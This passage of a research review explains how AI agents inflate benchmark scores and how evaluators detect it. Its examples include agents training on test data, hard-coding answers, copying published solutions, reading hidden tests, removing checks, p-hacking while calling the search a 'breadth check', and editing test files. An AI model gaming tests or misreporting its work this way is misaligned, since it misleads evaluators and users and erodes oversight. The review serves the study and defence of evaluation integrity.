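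As in EdgeBench, a fresh set of questions would help separate the two. Rank and colleagues did not run this test, so the size of the score inflation is unknown. Their main results avoid the problem by giving every flagged run the score of the untrained base model.

A second agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run and flagged those where it judged that benchmark data had gone into training, treating unclear cases as violations. In an extended set of runs, it produced 23 flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs, a rate of 14%. The researchers do not break the flags down by method, so it is not known how many involved questions disguised as synthetic data. They also acknowledge that the flagging agent may have missed some violations and flagged some runs wrongly.

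The flag rate averaged 14% but was much higher for HumanEval, which accounted for eight of the 12 flags and 12 of the 84 runs. None of the flags were for SmolLM3, one of the four base models. If each flag belongs to a separate run, the judge flagged eight of the nine HumanEval runs on the other three models.

Rank and colleagues note that Opus 4.6 was both the best agent overall and the most frequent violator, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such routes. The evidence for this is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, averaging 21.6% to Opus 4.6's 23.2%, and received no flags.

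Some violations may have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on BFCL's test questions, which the public copy stores in a section called "train". A person in a hurry could make the same mistake, but the resulting score would still be worthless.

### Hiding the true parameters from the programmer

One remedy is to divide the work, so that the agent that writes the analysis never sees the numbers used to generate the data. Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, built such a system for questions about cause and effect, such as whether a treatment helps patients. It works in four steps:

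1. Two agents write and criticise a study plan, which states what to measure and which assumptions the analysis needs.
2. Other agents turn the plan into a generator of synthetic data with a known effect. They also make up to three data sets that break one of the assumptions.
3. A coding agent writes the analysis from the plan, without access to the generator's true parameters.
4. The system runs the analysis on the synthetic data and compares the output with the truth. If the two disagree, a fixing agent revises the code and the system tries again, for up to 12 rounds with up to five repairs in each.

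The fourth step could let back in the hard-coded answers that the third step keeps out. Suppose the true effect is 2.0, the fixing agent knows that it lies between −10 and 10, and an estimate passes if it is within 0.1. The passing window is then one hundredth of the range. If a failure message includes the expected value, the next version of the code can return it. If the message gives only "too high" or "too low", seven attempts are enough, because each reply halves the range. If the message gives only "pass" or "fail", finding the value could take 100 attempts, so 12 rounds would usually not be enough.

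The agent can reach the right number without aiming for it. Each repair might change which patients the analysis includes or which variables it adjusts for. If a wrong analysis has a one-in-ten chance of coming close enough to the truth to pass, the chance that at least one of 12 independent attempts passes is 72%, and the system would approve an analysis that passed by luck.

Girshovitz and colleagues report that they isolated the true parameters from every agent that writes code, but they do not specify how much of the comparison the fixing agent sees, and they did not test for a leak. A simple test would be to freeze the approved code and run it on new synthetic data with a different effect. Their generator can also produce data with no effect, so running the script on data with and without the effect would expose one that always returned 2.0.

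Hiding the numbers also leaves a larger circularity, because the same plan shapes both the data and the analysis. Suppose the plan assumes that age is the only thing that influences both who receives a drug and who recovers. The generator then produces patients for whom this is true, the code adjusts for age, and the estimate matches the known effect. If doctors actually give the drug to the sickest patients, the analysis is wrong, but no amount of synthetic data from that plan will reveal the error. The Korean dialect pipeline had the same problem because it used the same inventory of features for both the data and the metric.

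The best evidence therefore comes from data that the system did not make. The researchers compared the full system with a single script from Claude Opus 4.6 on 33 published studies. The system's estimates were closer to the published ones when the questions were precisely worded, with an average scaled error of 29.9% against the script's 39.3%, but the script's estimates were closer when the questions were vague. The system also failed to give a confidence interval more often than the script, in 11 cases against 7 for precise questions and 13 against 5 for vague ones.

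The system deliberately omitted some of those intervals because it had concluded that the data could not support a causal claim. Girshovitz and colleagues regard these refusals as the main benefit, and refusing is better than giving a confident wrong answer. But they do not separate the scripts that passed the synthetic tests from those that ran out of rounds, so the results don't show whether passing predicts accuracy on real data. The full system also cost about $12 to $13 per study, versus about 15 cents for the single script.

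### Removing the signal

A second remedy is to destroy the pattern in the data and see whether the agent still finds it. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) did this by shuffling every column of a table separately. If the table lists class sizes and exam results for a set of schools, shuffling gives each school a random class size and a random exam result. The original numbers remain, but any link between them is gone.

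The agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, answered a yes-or-no question about each table on a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 100 (a firm yes). The researchers ran it 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data. In both sets of runs, they also made changes that should not affect a competent analyst, such as renaming the columns or adding a sentence to the question to favour one answer.

They then applied two checks. The first requires the average answer on the real data to be reliably above 50. The second compares the spread of answers on real and shuffled data through the overlap coefficient:

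overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

Here the curves f and g show how often the agent gives each answer x on the real and the shuffled data, respectively. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of answers never coincide and 1 if they are identical. The agent passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

Of 11 published data sets, five passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on Californian schools, passed only the first, which shows why the second is useful. The agent's average answer for the schools was 55.8, slightly higher than the 53.5 for a data set on mortgages that passed both. But the overlap was 0.28 for the schools and 0.10 for the mortgages, so the agent's "yes" about the schools was less clearly a response to the data. Each of the 11 data sets got a positive answer in at least one run.

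On shuffled data, the agent sometimes reported a strong relationship. Rewolinski and colleagues found that it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the most favourable result. When asked how stable its conclusion was, the agent gave estimates that correlated only weakly with the actual results, at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

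This kind of check can catch a built-in rule or miss it, depending on what the evaluator shuffles. The table compares the classifier that contains the rule with a program that can learn any rule of this kind, again using the coloured shapes. Half the rows are labelled "accept", so guessing scores 50%.

| Change to the data | Program that learns | Program with the rule built in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
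| Shuffle all labels | about 50% | about 50% |
| Shuffle the training labels only | about 50% | 100% |
| Use a new, unrelated rule | 100% | about 50% |

Shuffling only the training labels distinguishes the two programs, because a program that still scores 100% cannot have learned from them. Shuffling the test labels too would hide the difference, because no program can predict random labels. However, shuffling everything is a good way to catch an agent that replaces the supplied data. If The AI Scientist v2 had received pure noise and tested its program on new data of its own, it could still have reported 100%.

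Passing both of Rewolinski and colleagues' checks shows only that the agent responds to something in the data. The response could still be biased, or the effect tiny. When the researchers compared the real data with data containing a weak signal instead of none, two of the five data sets that had passed no longer did. Shuffling every column also breaks the links between variables, such as age and income. An agent might detect that the shuffled table looks odd and answer more cautiously, which would make its answers on the real and shuffled data differ more than the signal alone would. The researchers suggest developing checks that preserve these links.

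### Replaying the agent on resampled data

The third remedy deals with an agent that uses real data but chooses its analysis after seeing the results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, which should happen in only 5% of tests where there is no effect. This 5% rate no longer holds if an agent tries many analyses and reports the best. With six independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 26%.

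*Inference after coding agents* tested four agents on simulated data from a job-support programme that had no effect on anything. Each agent was asked for one "compelling, defensible finding". The rate of reporting a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for GPT-6-Luna. An agent would need to run about 76 independent tests to reach 98% by chance alone.

The proposed correction uses the fact that an evaluator can rerun an agent from the start, which is impossible with a human researcher who remembers the first attempt:

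1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value, u.
2. The evaluator draws many random subsets of the data and runs the agent's code on each. The subsets where the p-value is at most u are favourable, and the rest are unfavourable.
3. Fresh copies of the agent start from the original prompt on subsets of both kinds. The evaluator records the share that choose the same analysis again, a₁ for favourable subsets and a₀ for unfavourable ones.
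4. The corrected p-value is u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

The p-value stays at u if the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups (a₁ = a₀), and rises if the agent chooses it mainly when the result looks good.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna looked for a link between immigration and support for welfare in survey data from 46 countries. It tried six outcomes, picked the one with the clearest negative estimate, and reported p = 0.0123. In its log, it called the search a "breadth check". Fresh copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. The agent had been selective, despite its description, but the formula gives a corrected p-value of about 0.03, which is still significant.

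The figures were much more extreme on the job-support data, where copies of the agent chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsets and only 0.31% of unfavourable ones. At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 becomes about 0.25. With 640 replays for each analysis, the correction cut the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. On data from three real studies with a treatment that could not have had any effect, it cut the share from 97.1% to 5.9% with 240 replays for each analysis.

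The correction misses some real effects and requires a large number of agent runs. When the simulated programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test rejected its null hypothesis only 49% of the time. With a rise of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%. A researcher who already knows what to test should therefore fix the analysis beforehand. Replay is more useful when the agent needs freedom to explore, but it works poorly if the agent rarely makes the same choice twice.

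The correction also assumes that the code works as described and that the agent accurately reports what it did, an assumption the paper calls "Trust your agent". It therefore doesn't address the fault that The AI Scientist v2 displayed. Suppose an agent's code ignores the supplied data and generates its own random data each time. Its p-value then varies for reasons unrelated to the subset, so the labels "favourable" and "unfavourable" are arbitrary. Fresh copies choose the analysis equally often in both groups, so a₁ equals a₀ and the correction leaves the reported p-value unchanged. An evaluator has to confirm that the code used the real data before replay can help.

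## How evaluators establish where a score came from

Evaluators designed most of the checks described so far for one benchmark at a time. Shuffling a table's columns, for example, helps test causal discovery but not a compiler. With more general methods, evaluators examine the record of a run, write new tests for a finished program, or check how well a program with no language model does on the same task. Researchers have measured the error rates of some of these methods, and several are high.

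### Exposure, use and credit

HackDetect, an audit procedure by Shao and colleagues, counts a score as misleading if the benchmark exposed something it should have withheld, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result.

They sort exposures into five sources:

- Answer source: public material contains the answer. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the task's identifier included the ID of the public code change that had already solved it. The agent downloaded the project's history, found that change and copied its files.
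- Hidden state: the evaluator left private material where the agent could read it. In another SWE-bench Pro task, the agent found the corrected code and the hidden tests in its own container, and submitted the corrected code.
- Generation mechanism: the way a program built the task gives something away, such as a guessable seed.
- Interaction feedback: the grader's replies reveal the answers, as in EdgeBench's fluid-flow task.
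- Evaluation pipeline: the software that runs and scores submissions has a weakness. In a case that Shao and colleagues constructed, a speed test used the same inputs for its warm-up and its timed runs. An agent's code stored the results during the warm-up and then looked them up in about 0.009 milliseconds.

The audit begins after the run, when software searches the records for suspicious events, such as an agent reading a private file. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, then judges each event using the task description, the submitted files and the grader's output. The judge can open saved files but cannot run code or change a score. It must cite the exact events and lines supporting its verdict, and a further check compares those citations with the records.

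Evaluators need evidence for all three links. A score is still valid if the agent reads a hidden file but uses nothing from it, or submits copied labels but gets no credit for them. The only exception is a fault entirely inside the grader, which can make a score misleading even when the agent has exploited nothing. In WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks, an agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise and then stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check rejected the empty submission, but the grader gave it full marks.

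One AutoLab task provided a negative control. The agent had to write a fast hash join, a program that matches rows from two tables. The designers had left the expected number of matches and a checksum in a readable folder, so a program could have returned both without joining anything. The agent wrote a real join and never opened the folder. Shao and colleagues recorded that the answers were exposed but did not count the score as misleading.

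### From 0% to 67% of runs

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share with a finding ranged from 0% to 67.0%, but the percentages do not all measure the same thing.

The highest rate came from Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks. Of 960 attempts, 494 passed, and the judge found a problem in 331 of those. In most of the 331, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 were similar, at 65.0% and 69.7%, which suggests that the problem lies mainly in the benchmark.

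AutoLab's rate was almost the same, at 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%). This figure counts every task with an exposure, whether or not the agent used it, so it includes the legitimate hash join and doesn't measure how often agents cheated.

For five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so the rates of 5.7% to 21.7% don't represent the benchmarks as a whole. Five sets of runs, four of them from internal test suites, had no findings. Pooling everything would give a rate of 18%, but that depends mostly on which runs the researchers chose to audit.

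Score inflation requires a second score from the same task without the shortcut:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

Shao and colleagues had a suitable comparison in five cases.

| Case | Score with the shortcut | Score without it | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench: full marks for an empty summary | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| EdgeBench: program synthesis, with forbidden code hidden from the integrity check | 0.980 | 0.121 | 0.859 |
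| EdgeBench: fluid flow, with targets recovered from feedback | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 |
| Causal graph, with columns in causal order | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science: answers close to the source paper | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 |

These are individual cases, so we can't average them to estimate how much a typical score is inflated. The Frontier Science figure is less certain than the others. It compares answers that closely matched the source paper with answers that did not, but an agent that correctly worked out the result itself would also closely match the paper. Rerunning the same agent with the paper blocked would be a better test.

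### Why generator shortcuts are harder to see

Public answers accounted for 303 of the 352 misleading scores mentioned earlier, compared with seven for patterns in a generator. Much of this difference comes from Frontier Science, whose source papers were online. The other benchmarks had only 100 findings between them, so at least 252 of the 352 must come from Frontier Science.

Agents probably also look up answers more often than they exploit a generator because designers often build tasks from published papers and old bug fixes, which any agent with a search tool can find. To exploit a generator, an agent has to notice a pattern and write code that depends on it.

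A looked-up answer usually leaves evidence that someone unfamiliar with the benchmark can recognise, such as a search query, a download or copied text. The causal-graph program that relied on column order left no such evidence, and its code looked like ordinary modelling. The clue in the bandit case was the run's activity, in which the agent's code tried about 200,000 seeds.

Shao and colleagues gave generator patterns the highest difficulty rating and public answers the lowest. They based these ratings on their own judgement of the cases and did not measure how often auditors miss each kind.

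### How often LLM judges are wrong

Shao and colleagues compared their judge's output with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs. People had found that 38 of these runs copied the source. The judge flagged 31 runs for copying, 29 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76. It also matched all 21 human labels on a sample of MLS-Bench runs, including some where the agent read a hidden file but didn't use it.

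*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) used language models to search for runs in which the agent had accidental access to the answer. In one, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph, but it read the labels from the plotting code instead. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four judges on 1,577 coding examples.

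| Source | Judge | Problem runs caught | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 76% | 17% (2 of 12) |
| Mohl and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% |
| Mohl and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% |
| Mohl and colleagues | Either of the two | 75% | 20% |
| *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* | Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% |
| *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% |
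| *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* | Qwen3-235B | 67% | 3.5% |
| *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* | GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% |

The results in the last four rows may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the judges' prompts and thresholds using the same examples. Mohl and colleagues' human graders could see the model's verdict before giving their own, which may have increased agreement.

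Shao and colleagues' sample also made the judge's flags look more reliable, because 38 of the 53 runs were copies. If only 10 of 1,000 runs contained a problem, GPT-5.4 would catch seven but also flag about 158 sound runs. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct, so people would have to check every one.

Judges also depend on what the record contains. Mohl and colleagues note that a transcript cannot reveal a fault in the scoring function. Answers recalled from training usually leave no trace either, so Shao and colleagues left three such runs out of their positive class. One exception came from a hacking task, where Claude Opus 4.6 used a program's secret key without looking for it and wrote that the key "is known to be" that value. Both judges noticed, but neither they nor the human grader could decide whether this was a leak or ordinary expertise.

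Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, recorded events in the software around the agent, including which files the grader received. With those records, their system was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had used an exposed shortcut, compared with 36% for a detector that saw only the transcript. In one of their tasks, an agent matched company records by analysing the supplied data, while another downloaded the hidden labels. Both got full marks, so finding the leak in the task did not show which agent had used it.

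### The US government's transcript reviews

CAISI, the US government centre whose examples of cheating appeared earlier, used language models to review its own past evaluations, as described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three models read each transcript along with the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept cases averaging at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating appeared to have succeeded.

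NIST published the resulting rates as lower bounds:

| Benchmark | How the agent succeeded | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a general fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting a given software flaw) | Crashed the server by some other means | 4.8% |

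CAISI traced all of the 0.2%, which includes hard-coding, to one of the five models, OpenAI's o4-mini. On five of 498 tasks (1.0%), o4-mini passed by removing checks from the code or adding logic that handled only the test cases. Averaging across the five models made its rate look one-fifth as large.

Attempted shortcuts failed much more often than they succeeded. For instance, several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring software restored the originals before grading.

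Rare cheating is easy to miss in a spot check. If 0.2% of runs contain it, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 82% of the time. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many transcripts an evaluator would need to read to rule out a rate of 5% or more. If the rate is 5% and people recognise 80% of cases, each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing one, so the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. If a language model reads the transcripts instead and detects only half the cases, the evaluator would need about 120.

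The reviewer models raised many false alarms at first. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that they became significantly more reliable once they were given the intended solutions, and that clearer task rules also reduced false alarms. CAISI has not published a miss rate and acknowledges that the tool may still have missed cases. The transcripts come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the low rates may not apply to current models. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a later guide by CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and others, automated log analysis works best with human oversight and validation.

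### Writing new tests for each submission

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, check the finished program for behaviour that the original tests overlooked. Their system works on submissions that have already passed a coding benchmark:

1. An agent lists the requirements in the task description and looks for ones that the submission may violate.
2. It also looks for signs of hard-coding. For example, it compares numbers and strings in the submission with those in the official tests, and slightly changes any input that the code treats as a special case.
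3. It writes a test for each suspected fault and keeps the test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it.
4. If the submission fails, a second agent checks that the task description really required the behaviour. This agent may not use the reference solution to infer extra requirements.

The resulting test is evidence that other people can rerun, which is an advantage over a judge's opinion.

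One submission to the Open Library project shows how extra tests can catch hard-coding. The task was to move readers' notes from one book record to another without deleting notes that conflicted, and to report the number of conflicts. The official test had exactly one conflict, and the submitted code returned 1 whenever there was any conflict. It also abandoned the whole update, so notes that could have moved stayed where they were. New tests with several conflicts, and with a mix of conflicting and movable notes, exposed both faults. The example in the task description mentioned "one failure", so Yao and colleagues do not conclude that the model was deliberately gaming the test.

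Across five benchmarks, TestJack found violations in 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions, or 34.4%. Counting those submissions as failures lowers the success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. DeepSWE accounted for 1,240 of them, and the violation rate across the other four benchmarks was 18.6%.

The 34.4% includes ordinary mistakes as well as shortcuts. In a task for the music server Navidrome, for example, an agent wrote code to save the locations of album artwork but never created the database column to hold them. The official test checked only that the program could find the image files. Yao and colleagues do not say how many of the 1,545 submissions contained hard-coded answers.

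TestJack also misses any shortcut that produces a correct program. For example, if an agent downloads the official fix and submits it, the program will pass every test that the reference solution passes. TestJack does not count a fault when the description only implies the requirement and more than half of the models fail to meet it. This avoids penalizing agents for unclear instructions, but a shortcut that most models take could also go uncounted.

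These verdicts have no human-checked error rate, but Yao and colleagues compared the full audit with a cheaper version, which examines a few submissions per task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, the cheaper version found 72.4% of the faults that the full audit found, but only 49.2% of its rejections matched the full audit's. The cheaper version cost $4,037, or about $1.40 per submission, compared with roughly $9 for the full audit. Much of the disagreement came from vague task descriptions.

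Three audits of SWE-bench Verified looked at different models, runs and faults, so their rates differ without contradicting each other. CAISI found successful cheating in about 0.3% of all runs. Yao and colleagues found a violated requirement in 7.6% of passing submissions, and Shao and colleagues found shortcuts in 21.7% of runs selected as suspicious. Reporting any one of these as "the cheating rate" on SWE-bench Verified would be misleading.

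### Baselines with no language model

An evaluator can test a benchmark by running a program that contains no language model. If the program scores about as well as the leading models, their scores are weak evidence of what they can do. One such baseline, an agent that returned empty responses, beat GPT-4o on τ-bench's airline tasks.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, a test built around artificial trade records. An agent has to collect all the records from an unreliable online service, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the result with a short report. Models from the Kimi and Claude families both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8.

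The harness retried failed requests, moved from page to page, removed duplicates, and assembled and submitted the data. The language model only had to fill in a few fields. In a follow-up test, all seven models' submissions were identical, byte for byte.

Another fault was that the grader never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. It checked, for example, whether the number of records matched the number in the agent's own report. Zhang and colleagues gave it several submissions of known quality. With a tidy report, correct records and invented records both scored 0.987, and an empty file scored 0.648. Pairing the correct records with a report that contradicted them lowered the score by 0.398.

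Zhang and colleagues changed both the grader and the harness. Fixing only one would not have been enough. A better grader would still have compared identical submissions from the harness. If only the harness had changed, leaving the work to the models, the submissions would have differed, but the old grader would have hidden many of the models' errors. The new grader compared the submitted records with the correct ones and gave an F1 score. Scores for eight models now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B.

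Some of the zeros may exaggerate how badly the weaker models handled the unreliable service. Under the new rules, a model also had to write out the whole cleaned data set, and it could fail at that even after making good decisions.

The rule-based program's 96.8 shows that Kimi and Claude didn't need the ability to do the task to get 97.5, but it doesn't prove that they lacked it. The 97.5 might still be useful to someone choosing a complete system, provided that the grader checks the data, but the credit belongs to the people who wrote the harness. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that designers either leave the important decisions to the model or describe the result as the score of the whole system.

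A baseline can score well even when nothing is wrong, because some useful tasks are easy to automate. If the baseline scores poorly, a more capable agent may still be able to use shortcuts such as finding a published solution or recovering a seed.

### Choosing a method

The table compares these methods with those from earlier sections. No single method covers every kind of shortcut, but those that take the least effort can help an evaluator decide which programs need closer inspection.

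| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | Stored answers and special cases in short programs | Generator patterns that look like normal assumptions; code spread over many files | Expert time, which rises quickly with the length of the program |
| Error size | Exact answers where a real method would leave some error | Stored answers with added noise; it also wrongly flags programs that use the same method as the reference | Almost nothing |
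| Rerun on changed data | Stored answers and rules that no longer fit | Programs that adapt a stored answer when the change is too simple | A new reference, and a submission that includes its fitting step |
| Held-out tests | Code that handles only the visible test cases | A built-in copy of the generator; published solutions; gaps shared with the visible tests | Little computing, but someone has to write the tests and keep them hidden; about $9 per submission when an agent writes them individually |
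| No-op ablation | Components that contribute nothing to the score | Shortcuts inside a component that the program does use | Finding the right function and running the tests again |
| No-model baseline | Points that come from the harness or a careless grader | Shortcuts that only a capable agent can find | One simple program for each benchmark |
| LLM judge | Lookups, copied files and special cases that appear in the record | Most memorised answers and hidden grader faults; between 13% and 58% of problem runs in the tests above | Model fees, and people to check the flags |
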